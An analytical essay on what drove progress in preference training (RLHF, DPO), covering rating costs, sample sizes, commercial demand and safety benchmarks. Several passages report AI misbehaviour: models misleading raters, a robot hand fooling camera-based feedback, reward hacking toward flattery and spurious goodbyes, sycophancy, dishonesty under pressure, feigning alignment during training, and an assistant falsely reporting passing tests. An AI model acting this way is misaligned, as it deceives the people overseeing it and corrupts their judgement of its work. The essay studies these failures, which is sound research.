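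Visitors to Arena vote for free, so developers get human judgements without paying raters, but they have to wait for the votes. The site opened in May 2023 and had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), or about 4,100 a day on average. If it had spread these two-model comparisons evenly across 100 models, each model would have needed nine or ten days to collect 780 votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports good agreement between the public's votes and those of expert raters. The leaderboard is still widely cited in 2026. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses its votes to argue that people's standards have risen. That would complicate comparisons between years but matter less when two models compete at the same time.

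Tests on live users require a model that is nearly ready for release. In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares measures such as the share of positive ratings or how often people return. These tests need no paid raters, but any fault in the new version reaches real users. They also need a lot of data, because each user rates only one version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in positive ratings from 60% to 61%, the developer needs about 37,500 ratings in each group. A popular assistant may collect that many in a day, while a small one may need months. The developer doesn't have to check separately that the results agree with human judgement, because users' reactions are what the test is meant to measure.

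### What a reliable comparison costs

Suppose a new model wins 55% of its comparisons with the old one. The developer wants to know whether it is really better or was lucky in the sample. With $n$ independent comparisons and no ties, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the observed win rate by roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

If one model beats another in 55% of comparisons, ruling out an even split at 95% confidence requires a margin of error below 5 percentage points, which takes about 385 comparisons. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its margin is about 11 points, and a 55% win rate on it could easily be luck.

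Even 385 comparisons are too few to find such an improvement reliably. If the true win rate is 55%, about half of all samples will show a lower one, and the interval will then include 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

Small improvements are expensive to confirm even when each comparison is cheap, because the number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the improvement shrinks. A true win rate of 60% takes fewer than 200 comparisons to detect, while 52% takes about 4,900.

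Noisy raters make checking more expensive because more comparisons are needed to detect an improvement. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all their disagreements were random mistakes, each contractor would be wrong on about 16% of comparisons, and a true win rate of 57.4% would look like 55%. Detecting that improvement would take 780 comparisons, instead of about 360 with perfectly consistent raters.

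At Data Annotation's rate of $25 to $50 an hour for general work, and assuming five minutes a comparison, raters' pay would come to about $800 to $1,600 for 385 comparisons (32 hours) and about $1,600 to $3,250 for 780 (65 hours). The vendor's own charge would be extra. Twenty raters working at the same time would finish the 780 comparisons in a little over three hours. A model judge that saw each of those pairs in both orders would make 1,560 judgements, costing about $16 at one cent each.

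Comparisons that need expertise take much longer. If each took half an hour, 780 comparisons would cost $29,250 to $58,500 at Data Annotation's specialist rates and take 20 specialists about two and a half working days. Cheap checking therefore explains progress on everyday requests better than it explains progress on difficult professional work.

Testing many changes also produces false successes. Out of 40 changes that make no difference, about one will pass the 95% test as an improvement by chance. A careful team rechecks promising results on fresh comparisons, which it can afford to do when comparisons cost this little.

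### Checking whether a model is honest or safe

A rater's choice shows which answer the rater prefers, but not whether the answer is true, whether it omits something the model had evidence for, or whether it would help someone who had disguised a dangerous request. Critics of the cheap-checking view can therefore object that only preference is cheap to check. If so, cheap checking explains why people came to like the answers more, but not the progress on honesty and safety.

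Leike and Wei both make points that support this objection. Leike says that the preference scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT missed problems such as unsafe responses, and he expected models to learn to fool human evaluators eventually. He also observes that poor products often flood the market when buyers can't easily judge them, as with nutritional supplements. Wei notes that an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. Testing a diet takes years, far longer than proposing one.

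When Malik and colleagues built *RewardBench 2*, they had GPT-4o sort answers to factual questions into accurate and inaccurate ones, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check the result. The two models disagreed on about 30% of the examples, which the researchers threw out. For mathematics, they checked every example by hand because even the best models were unreliable judges.

Safety also depends on failures that may be very rare. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous answers to fewer than one in 10,000 requests needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. At five minutes per answer and the general rates above, checking them would cost $62,500 to $125,000. The result would hold only for requests like those in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones. Leike points out that a malicious AI system trying to deceive people could plant a hidden flaw in another model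 by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know of the trick would miss it.

Some safety checks are cheap, however. *RewardBench* includes a quick test of whether a reward model scores refusals above compliance for dangerous requests, but not for harmless requests that merely sound alarming. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, describes a more ambitious check in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One model tries to make another misbehave, for example by threatening to shut it down, and a third judges the transcript. Leike calls this automated auditing the best available measure of alignment but "very imperfect", partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and he says the audits helped guide the work. This suggests fast checking can speed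 up safety research too, at least for misbehaviour that an auditor can provoke and recognise.

Leike also says that having something to measure was not enough on some difficult tasks whose answers are a matter of judgement. Anthropic's researchers spent much of 2025 on these tasks and made little progress, even though they had labels for some of them. Leike doesn't know why, but his best guess is that these particular tasks didn't benefit from reasoning. He expects checking to become harder once people can no longer understand what models do on many tasks, because researchers would then be optimising a score they couldn't inspect or fully trust.

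## The case that commercial demand drove both

Commercial demand may explain both the large budgets and the cheap checking. A company that sells an assistant pays for preference data because answers that people prefer bring in customers. Those customers then show the company which answers they like, at almost no extra cost. A developer with a popular product therefore tends to have plenty of money and a quick way to check its work, while a research group without a product often has neither.

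### How demand produces money and ratings

Commercial demand increases a company's budget through revenue, or through investors who expect revenue later. The company spends part of the money on raters, researchers and computing, and the model improves. Demand also makes checking cheaper, because users supply the requests the company needs for testing, react to the answers, and take part in A/B tests, all without pay. Money and checking then reinforce each other. A company with money can offer a free version, which attracts more users to learn from, and a company that sees results within days takes less risk when it spends more.

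A better model attracts more customers, which starts the process again. Early results can also bring in money before there are many customers, if investors or rival companies conclude from them that the method will sell.

If an analyst compared ten developers and found that those who spent the most improved the most, the analyst would probably also find that those with the most user ratings improved the most, because a popular product brings in both money and ratings. These findings would not be two separate pieces of evidence, since both patterns could appear even if only money, or only ratings, had any effect.

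On this view, money and checking still improve the model. If a charity had given an alignment team the same budget and supply of judgements, the team should have progressed about as fast. Commercial demand explains why preference training, unlike other alignment research, got both at once.

### InstructGPT as a product

At the start of 2022, OpenAI's only commercial product was its API, according to Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022). The API let paying customers send text to GPT-3 and get text back. That January, OpenAI made InstructGPT the API's default model after more than a year of beta testing. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

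Customers had already shaped the training by supplying many of the prompts through the Playground, a web page where they could try the models. A recurring notice there told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from any one customer and tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose requests they had kept out of the training data. At this stage, paid contractors still wrote and ranked the answers.

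The customers' questions were very useful because they showed what people wanted from the model, which a laboratory without customers would have had to guess. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. When raters compared these models with one trained only to imitate the contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, they preferred the FLAN model 30% of the time and the T0 model 27%. Public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while about 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

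Reinforcement learning on the contractors' preferences added a further gain of similar size, as raters preferred the full InstructGPT to the imitation-only model 73% of the time. They preferred it to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with that prompt. These figures are for models similar to the ones OpenAI sold, which were updated versions trained on the same human data by a slightly different method.

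Training InstructGPT took few resources. The largest version, including its supervised fine-tuning, took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the human feedback at about 20,000 hours, or about three months of full-time work for each of 40 contractors. At the $25 to $50 an hour that Data Annotation advertised in 2026, that work would cost $500,000 to $1 million, though OpenAI may have paid a different rate.

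Fine-tuning was a bargain for a product company that had already paid for pretraining. OpenAI describes it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that customers struggled to bring out with prompts. Running costs could also fall if customers were satisfied with a smaller model. The computing needed for each word grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so a 1.3-billion-parameter model needs less than 1% as much as GPT-3. The company could then charge less or keep the savings. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post published soon after the release, argues that the reduction in size should interest even researchers who care only about capabilities.

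Preference training lowered scores on some academic tests, and OpenAI worried that developers would not adopt an alignment method that made models worse at things people cared about. But the lost abilities mattered little to most customers. Kahn reports that beta customers much preferred InstructGPT. Some customers also told OpenAI that it was much less creative than the pretrained models, a fault that OpenAI had not found by running public benchmarks. OpenAI valued the API partly for this kind of feedback, on tasks that people were willing to pay for, and hoped that the results would lead other companies to invest more in alignment.

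### Did RLHF create the market for ChatGPT?

InstructGPT shows that preference training could improve a product cheaply, but not how much of the later boom in demand depended on it. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about this in early 2023 in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano was answering the charge that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up dangerous capabilities. He thought RLHF had made little difference to profits by then, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

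Habryka replied that he had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercialisation, and that ChatGPT had proved him right. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of this to RLHF. He thought nobody else was about to do the same work, because the only other laboratory with an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

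Christiano pointed out that ChatGPT was easy to use and that the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He expected that a version trained by imitation on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the improvement by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought RLHF was inevitable. As he understood it, the team of John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning, had built ChatGPT and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation.

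They disagreed less about the $10 billion than about its consequences. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including large companies' internal spending, which he guessed would be $200–500 billion in 2023. On that definition $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept it. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, but neither had data that could settle the matter.

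Habryka's argument holds only if three things are true: ChatGPT attracted investment that would not have arrived soon anyway, the best alternative to RLHF would have produced a much less saleable assistant, and other companies would have been slow to develop RLHF themselves. Christiano has less to prove, because the early research deserves little credit for the boom if either an assistant trained by imitation would have sold about as well or another team would soon have built RLHF.

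The best evidence on the alternative to RLHF came from comparing two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano based his view that RLHF had only a modest advantage on comparisons he had seen. Another participant had tested text-davinci-002 on dialogue several times and found ChatGPT clearly better. OpenAI may have used different data for the two text-davinci models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

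Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies. Relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, he argued that the result was unfit to sell. One participant blamed careless training instead, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. Another suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do more to prevent bad ones. That would reconcile much of the evidence, because comparisons on ordinary requests would show a small gain, yet a large company worried about its reputation might not release an assistant without RLHF.

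The dispute matters to the common-cause view because it concerns the role of demand. If Christiano is right, commercial demand would eventually have led companies to develop RLHF anyway, and alignment researchers made that happen sooner. If Habryka is right, the method came first and helped create the demand. Either way, demand cannot explain the early work, which Christiano says he and his colleagues did "before it was a big deal commercially". It better explains why so many companies adopted the method and kept improving it.

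### Training on users' reactions

A company with enough users can collect judgements from them as well as prompts. Users may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choose between two answers shown side by side. Whether they continue the conversation or come back the next day is also informative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how researchers at Meta trained on one such signal, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer.

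They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to return. Among new users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day answers given a heart went with 8% higher odds of still being active one to two weeks later, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may arise because people who already like a chatbot are more inclined both to give hearts and to return.

A heart applies to one answer, so there is no rejected answer to compare it with. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the probability $p$ that an answer would receive a heart, by minimising

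$$-\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

averaged over the data, where $s$ is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. A disadvantage of this method is that the model can't easily tell whether the user liked the answer or was simply enjoying the conversation. To see how much this mattered, they took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and trained on what was left. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on complete pairs.

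The main reward model was trained on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of answers, so collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million answers. Meta did not have to pay anyone to judge the answers, but a small company would have struggled to get that many hearts however much it paid.

The reward model also gave Meta a cheap way to check new versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in hearts measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions the true figure is uncertain (a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99), but even a correlation of 0.80 would help a team drop weak versions before any user saw them. One product supplied both the training data and the test, much as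 we would expect under the common-cause view.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training reward had the same weights on helpfulness and safety in all three, but a different weight on hearts in each. Reward models trained on paid experts' judgements scored helpfulness and safety. A training run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 processors, or about $18,000 to $37,000 assuming $3 per processor-hour. Each version received at least a million user prompts in the A/B test.

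| | Hearts ignored | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28% in the version that gave them the most weight. Han and colleagues say the improvement maintained helpfulness and safety, but their figures show some loss of both. They report a 16% fall in helpfulness, which is hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 is more informative because, under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the version that ignored hearts about 56% of the time if the gap were the same on every prompt.

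The chatbot's tone changed most, becoming more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye too often, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. In one case it repeatedly said "bye" to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts less weight. OpenAI faced a more serious version in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had been trained partly on user ratings and flattered users.

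### Demand for accurate answers

The main objection to the common-cause view is that customers also wanted accurate answers, but accuracy improved less steadily than style and helpfulness. A business that uses an assistant to summarise contracts or answer its customers' questions has a strong reason to pay for reliability, and Kahn lists invented facts among the problems that GPT-3's customers faced in 2022. If demand were enough to drive progress, accuracy should have improved about as steadily as the other two.

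InstructGPT did make some progress on truthfulness. On tasks where the answer had to come entirely from text the user supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which had made preference training look so cheap, did slightly worse on that test than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest version offered several theories and attributed some to experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

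The difference probably arises because users can judge tone at once but may never discover a factual error. Han and colleagues found that users often gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, and that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Collecting a hundred million more answers would not fix this if users couldn't spot the errors in them.

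A paying customer may also want something that is bad for the people who use its service. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. Training on that company's requests would satisfy demand without serving the users.

A defender of the common-cause view can reply that demand for accuracy still produces money, since companies that lose business over errors can pay specialists to check answers. But those checks are slow and expensive, so demand has supplied the budget without making checking cheap. The view holds up best for qualities that users can recognise themselves, such as a friendly tone or a clear explanation. The cost of checking accuracy depends mostly on how hard the facts are to establish, however many customers want them.

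## Whether better preference scores are progress in alignment

Anyone who explains progress in alignment by money, cheap checking or commercial demand assumes that such progress occurred. Developers mostly measured whether people preferred a new model's answers to an old one's, which is narrower than alignment. Researchers disagree about how much a better preference score helps to get AI systems to do what people intend.

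### RLHF as a first step

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano's defence of his early work does not depend on RLHF being a full solution. He expects simple versions to run into difficulties because people struggle to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. But he thinks researchers can hardly work on these problems productively until someone has built the basic method, since until then they can only argue about how it would fail. They would also have trouble interesting anyone in a speculative failure of RLHF while language models were failing in plenty of more mundane ways.

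Preference training did reduce the mundane failures. InstructGPT, for example, made things up less often than GPT-3. Whether this was alignment depends partly on what the word means. If a model is aligned to the extent that it tries to do what its user wants, InstructGPT looks more aligned than GPT-3, since it usually answered requests that GPT-3 merely continued. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows what either model is trying to do. On this view, OpenAI had taught GPT-3 a useful skill, and a more capable model with the same training could still have aims its developers would not want. Win rates can't settle the matter, because raters would prefer InstructGPT on either view.

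Christiano also values RLHF because more ambitious proposals use the same parts. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI systems on easier pieces of a task, then use those systems to help evaluate the whole task, which is too hard for them to evaluate alone. Like RLHF, both proposals involve learning a reward from judgements that are expensive to collect. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and started the team behind its first RLHF project on large language models, wanted from the outset to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate.

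Much of RLHF's value as alignment research therefore depends on what researchers later build with it. Some critics think it makes that later work harder, because training a model not to do things that look bad may hide the symptoms of problems that remain. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a weak overseer whose judgements a stronger one can check. He also thinks RLHF makes it much easier to produce realistic examples of overseers being misled, and that without it developers would have tried many cruder fixes for the same symptoms. His answer seems right for research but is less reassuring for products, because users see only the version with the visible faults trained away.

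Other critics believe that training on human evaluations cannot work at all for very capable systems. Christiano concedes that this would be a powerful argument against RLHF if it were true, because most of the benefits he claims for RLHF would not be real. He doubts it, partly because almost all the supporting arguments apply only to systems above human level, and it is unclear how far above. He also considers it an open question whether models will learn to feign good behaviour during training when developers take simple countermeasures, since the existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. Whether RLHF can work for very capable systems matters more to its value as alignment research than how much investment it attracted.

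### What better RLHF cannot fix

Christiano says that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment work, or even beneficial, and that researchers should be able to say which important failure their work addresses. The work he favours includes preventing failures too rare to show up in the training data, getting correct answers where people can't easily judge them, and fixing cases where a model's answers seem to leave out information the model has. By this standard, neither a change that wins 55% of comparisons on everyday requests nor a simpler algorithm such as DPO counts as alignment progress without some further argument.

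Casper, Davies and colleagues make a similar point in more detail in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They list 23 problems and call 13 of them tractable, meaning that better methods could reasonably address them within RLHF. They call the other 10 fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, though they acknowledge that the line between the two categories is not sharp.

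The problems listed as tractable include careless mistakes by raters, unrepresentative raters, and raters who deliberately corrupt the data. Developers can spend more to hire and supervise raters better, and use quick tests to find out whether that helped. The problems listed as fundamental include that people can't judge difficult work even with plenty of time, and that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. Spending more may reduce these problems but won't remove them.

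Casper and colleagues also consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled. A reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them, and training then pushes the language model towards whatever earns approval. They describe a robot hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers couldn't tell the difference. A second camera angle might have solved that. A language model can similarly mislead raters by sounding confident when it is wrong, and giving them more information may not help much. In one experiment Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed over half the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

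Comparisons can also work against answers whose merits are easy to overlook. In an example from the same paper, raters always see that answer A is worth 1. They recognise that answer B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and score it 0 in the other 60%. B's average score is 4, but it loses 60% of its comparisons with A, so training on comparisons favours A. B could be a legal summary with a warning about an obscure clause that most raters skip.

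Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually rely on human approval to test the finished model too, so failures in training and in evaluation tend to coincide. If raters believe a confident error during training, similar raters will probably believe it in the test, and the win rate will go up. If developers tested the model in some other way, these problems would not mislead them for long.

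Casper and colleagues still consider RLHF useful as one of several safety measures that ideally fail in different ways. They disagree with Christiano less than the word "fundamental" implies, since he also expects simple RLHF to need help from methods like debate. Whether RLHF combined with such methods would still count as RLHF is partly a question of terminology.

### Do preference scores measure capability?

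People tend to prefer the answers of a more capable model, so a developer could raise preference scores just by training a larger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely preference scores and other supposed measures of safety follow general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They took 26 chat models, with Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B among the most capable, and collected their scores on 12 capability tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that best separates the models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They scored each safety test so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability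 and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this with the computing used to train each model in place of capability, where they could find or estimate it.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (a model judges conversations) | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 0.621 | 0.615 |
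| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.668 | −0.668 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena largely measure capability, and that a laboratory could improve its scores on both without making its models safer. MT-Bench scores also rose with capability among base models (correlation 0.642), and some of the best base models scored higher than many chat models. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, so a developer could not have relied on scale to fix everything that people mean by alignment.

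The paper also collects intuitive arguments for and against alignment research, all of which it calls dubious without measurements. One is that companies have reduced human values to preferences about tasks such as code completion and copy-editing, turning alignment into "business alignment". The correlations fit that argument but don't prove it, because they don't show which qualities people were judging.

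The preference measures are less like capability tests than Ren and colleagues suggest. They note that capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. But the figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are correlations with a combined score, which is less noisy than any single test. If that score explains 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability test should correlate with it at about √0.708, or 0.84, a figure slightly inflated because the test is part of the score. Both preference measures are lower, Chatbot Arena by a wide margin. The Arena figure is also imprecise. Even if all 26 models had Arena ratings, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

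A high correlation would not show that a test has no value for safety, because a property can matter a great deal and still improve as models grow. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should prioritize problems that scale won't solve and leave such properties to the people building larger models.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied the paper, suggested another explanation for the correlations. More capable models may be safer because they usually came out later, when developers had more safety research to draw on. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the correlations do not establish any intrinsic or causal connection and that they depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which problems will persist.

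InstructGPT also shows why a comparison across many models can't show what preference training does to any one of them. Raters preferred even its smallest version to the full GPT-3, although preference training had lowered some academic scores. Something other than the capability measured by academic tests clearly raised preference scores in that experiment. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often stop holding the model fixed once a test becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust company announcements, but it doesn't undermine the experiments that did hold the model fixed.

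Later studies make it harder to treat safety as one quantity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety. Tests presented as measures of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked models' rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. They also found that tests with the same format sometimes agreed more than tests of the same concept. A shared format might explain part of the TruthfulQA result, since Ren and colleagues used its multiple-choice version and many of their capability tests were also multiple-choice.

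Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a safety test's correlation with capability can depend on how the test is scored. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. Scores that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, while scores that counted only how often the model recognised safe records correlated at 0.16. That second figure had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when the sample grew from seven models (a correlation of −0.64) to 18 (0.02). The correlations in *Safetywashing* deserve similar caution because they come from a few dozen models at most, though those samples are larger than the ones behind Wang and colleagues' early results.

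### From safety topic to standard practice

Research on preference training has grown rapidly since InstructGPT. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, a search of titles and abstracts for terms such as RLHF, reward model, DPO and preference optimisation finds 25 papers from 2021, 43 from 2022, 275 from 2023, 1,010 from 2024 and 1,777 from 2025. That is a 71-fold rise in four years, while papers matching a broader set of AI safety phrases rose about 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813.

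RLHF may have stopped being a safety topic because it succeeded, becoming ordinary machine learning once every developer used it to fine-tune commercial models. This interpretation fits the change of emphasis between the 2017 paper on human preferences and the DPO paper, but the counts alone can't confirm it. A keyword search counts a paper that uses DPO to improve translation the same as one about models that mislead their raters. It also somewhat exaggerates the growth, because nobody could have mentioned DPO before 2023 and some earlier work used other terms. Someone would have to read a sample of the 1,777 papers to estimate how many address an alignment failure of the kind Christiano describes.

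### Three outcomes to keep apart

After preference training, a model may be called "better aligned" because people prefer its answers, because it follows instructions better, or because it stays honest when raters cannot check its work. Suppose a user asks an assistant to repair a program without changing its tests, and to report any test that still fails. The user may prefer a clear, friendly and confident reply. To follow the instructions, the assistant must also leave the tests alone and report any failures. An honest assistant reports a failing test even if the user is unlikely to run it. An assistant that falsely reports success may please the user most and appear to have followed the instructions.

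Win rates, public votes and users' heart reactions measure whether people prefer a model's responses, and these scores have clearly improved. Instruction-following has improved too, at least since GPT-3, and a program can check whether a model followed some instructions, such as leaving the tests unchanged. Money, quick feedback and paying customers could plausibly explain much of the progress on both. Measuring honesty where raters cannot check a model's claims requires a different test, in which the researcher knows something that an ordinary rater would not.

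*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is a test of this kind. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts those beliefs under pressure to lie. No model in the main results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.873) but less honest (−0.599). These are again correlations across different models, all now old, and they don't show whether preference training made honesty better or worse. They do show that a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest, so honesty has to be tested separately.

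## Cases where money, checking and demand came apart

Budgets, fast checks and paying customers all grew as preference training spread, so we can't tell from the overall trend which of them drove its progress. Cases where one was present without another are more informative. The table compares four: the early RLHF work at OpenAI, DPO and the open models that used it, the shift towards automatic tests and written scoring guides, and an August 2026 study in which AI agents did alignment research.

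| Episode | Budget | Cost of checking | Commercial demand | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early RLHF, 2017–2020 | Small team, amount unpublished | Low for games, high for language | None at first | Months for games, about three years for language |
| DPO and open models, 2023–2024 | Low, but with expensive base models and a commercial model's labels | Low, often with GPT-4 as judge | Strong across the industry, weak for the university team | In commercial use within a year |
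| Verifiable rewards and scoring guides, 2024–2026 | High at companies, lower in open projects | Low once someone has written the test | Strong for coding, weak for school mathematics | Fast where good tests exist |
| AI agents as alignment researchers, 2026 | Under $1,000 per failure for running the agents | Low | Varied by failure | Large gains within 48 hours |

### OpenAI before it had a product

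When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, nobody was paying for anything like RLHF. He considered having a program supply the feedback, which would have saved the cost of raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more compelling. The first paper came out that June. By 2020 the team had a version for summarising text. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team then started applying RLHF to products.

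Christiano gives no budget, but the team bought little data by later standards. The largest dataset, from 2020, had 64,832 comparisons. If each took five minutes and raters were paid $25 to $50 an hour, they would have earned between $135,000 and $270,000 in total. Meta spent more than 500 times as much with Surge in 2024.

This rules out the strongest versions of two explanations, that preference training needed customers to get started and that it needed a budget like Meta's. Preference training still needed some money, because OpenAI paid the researchers and developed the GPT models they trained.

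Games were much easier to check than language. The game-playing agents of 2017 learned from people without seeing the score, but the researchers could use the score to tell whether the method was working. Summaries have no score, and after raters rewarded copying in 2019, the researchers needed another year to get a measurement they trusted. The method worked on games within months and on language after about three years, as we would expect if progress depends on easy checking.

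Language models were also much weaker at the start of that period. Christiano's unsuccessful mid-2017 prototype used an LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformers behind the GPT models. His colleagues then had to build the infrastructure for training large language models while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. He had set two deadlines for 2018 and says both were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Slow checking probably caused some of the delay, but better base models might have shortened it as much as faster checking would have.

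### A university method and its borrowed resources

The six inventors of DPO worked at Stanford and had no assistant to sell or large workforce of raters. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run than RLHF, so other small teams could afford to use it. In *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited it as proof that universities could still do leading work on language models. He noted that Mistral had already used DPO in its Mixtral model.

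Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) showed in *Zephyr* how little DPO could cost. Their team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model into Zephyr-7B without hiring any raters. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, or about $100 to $200 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, which was trained using 1.4 million human comparisons. On AlpacaEval, the larger model had a slightly higher win rate, 92.7% against 90.6%.

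Zephyr's developers, Tunstall and colleagues, relied on GPT-4 instead of human raters. Their preference data came from *UltraFeedback* (2023), which contains 63,967 prompts, each with four answers from language models. GPT-4 gave every answer separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, for a total of more than a million scores. For each prompt, the developers took the answer with the highest average score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

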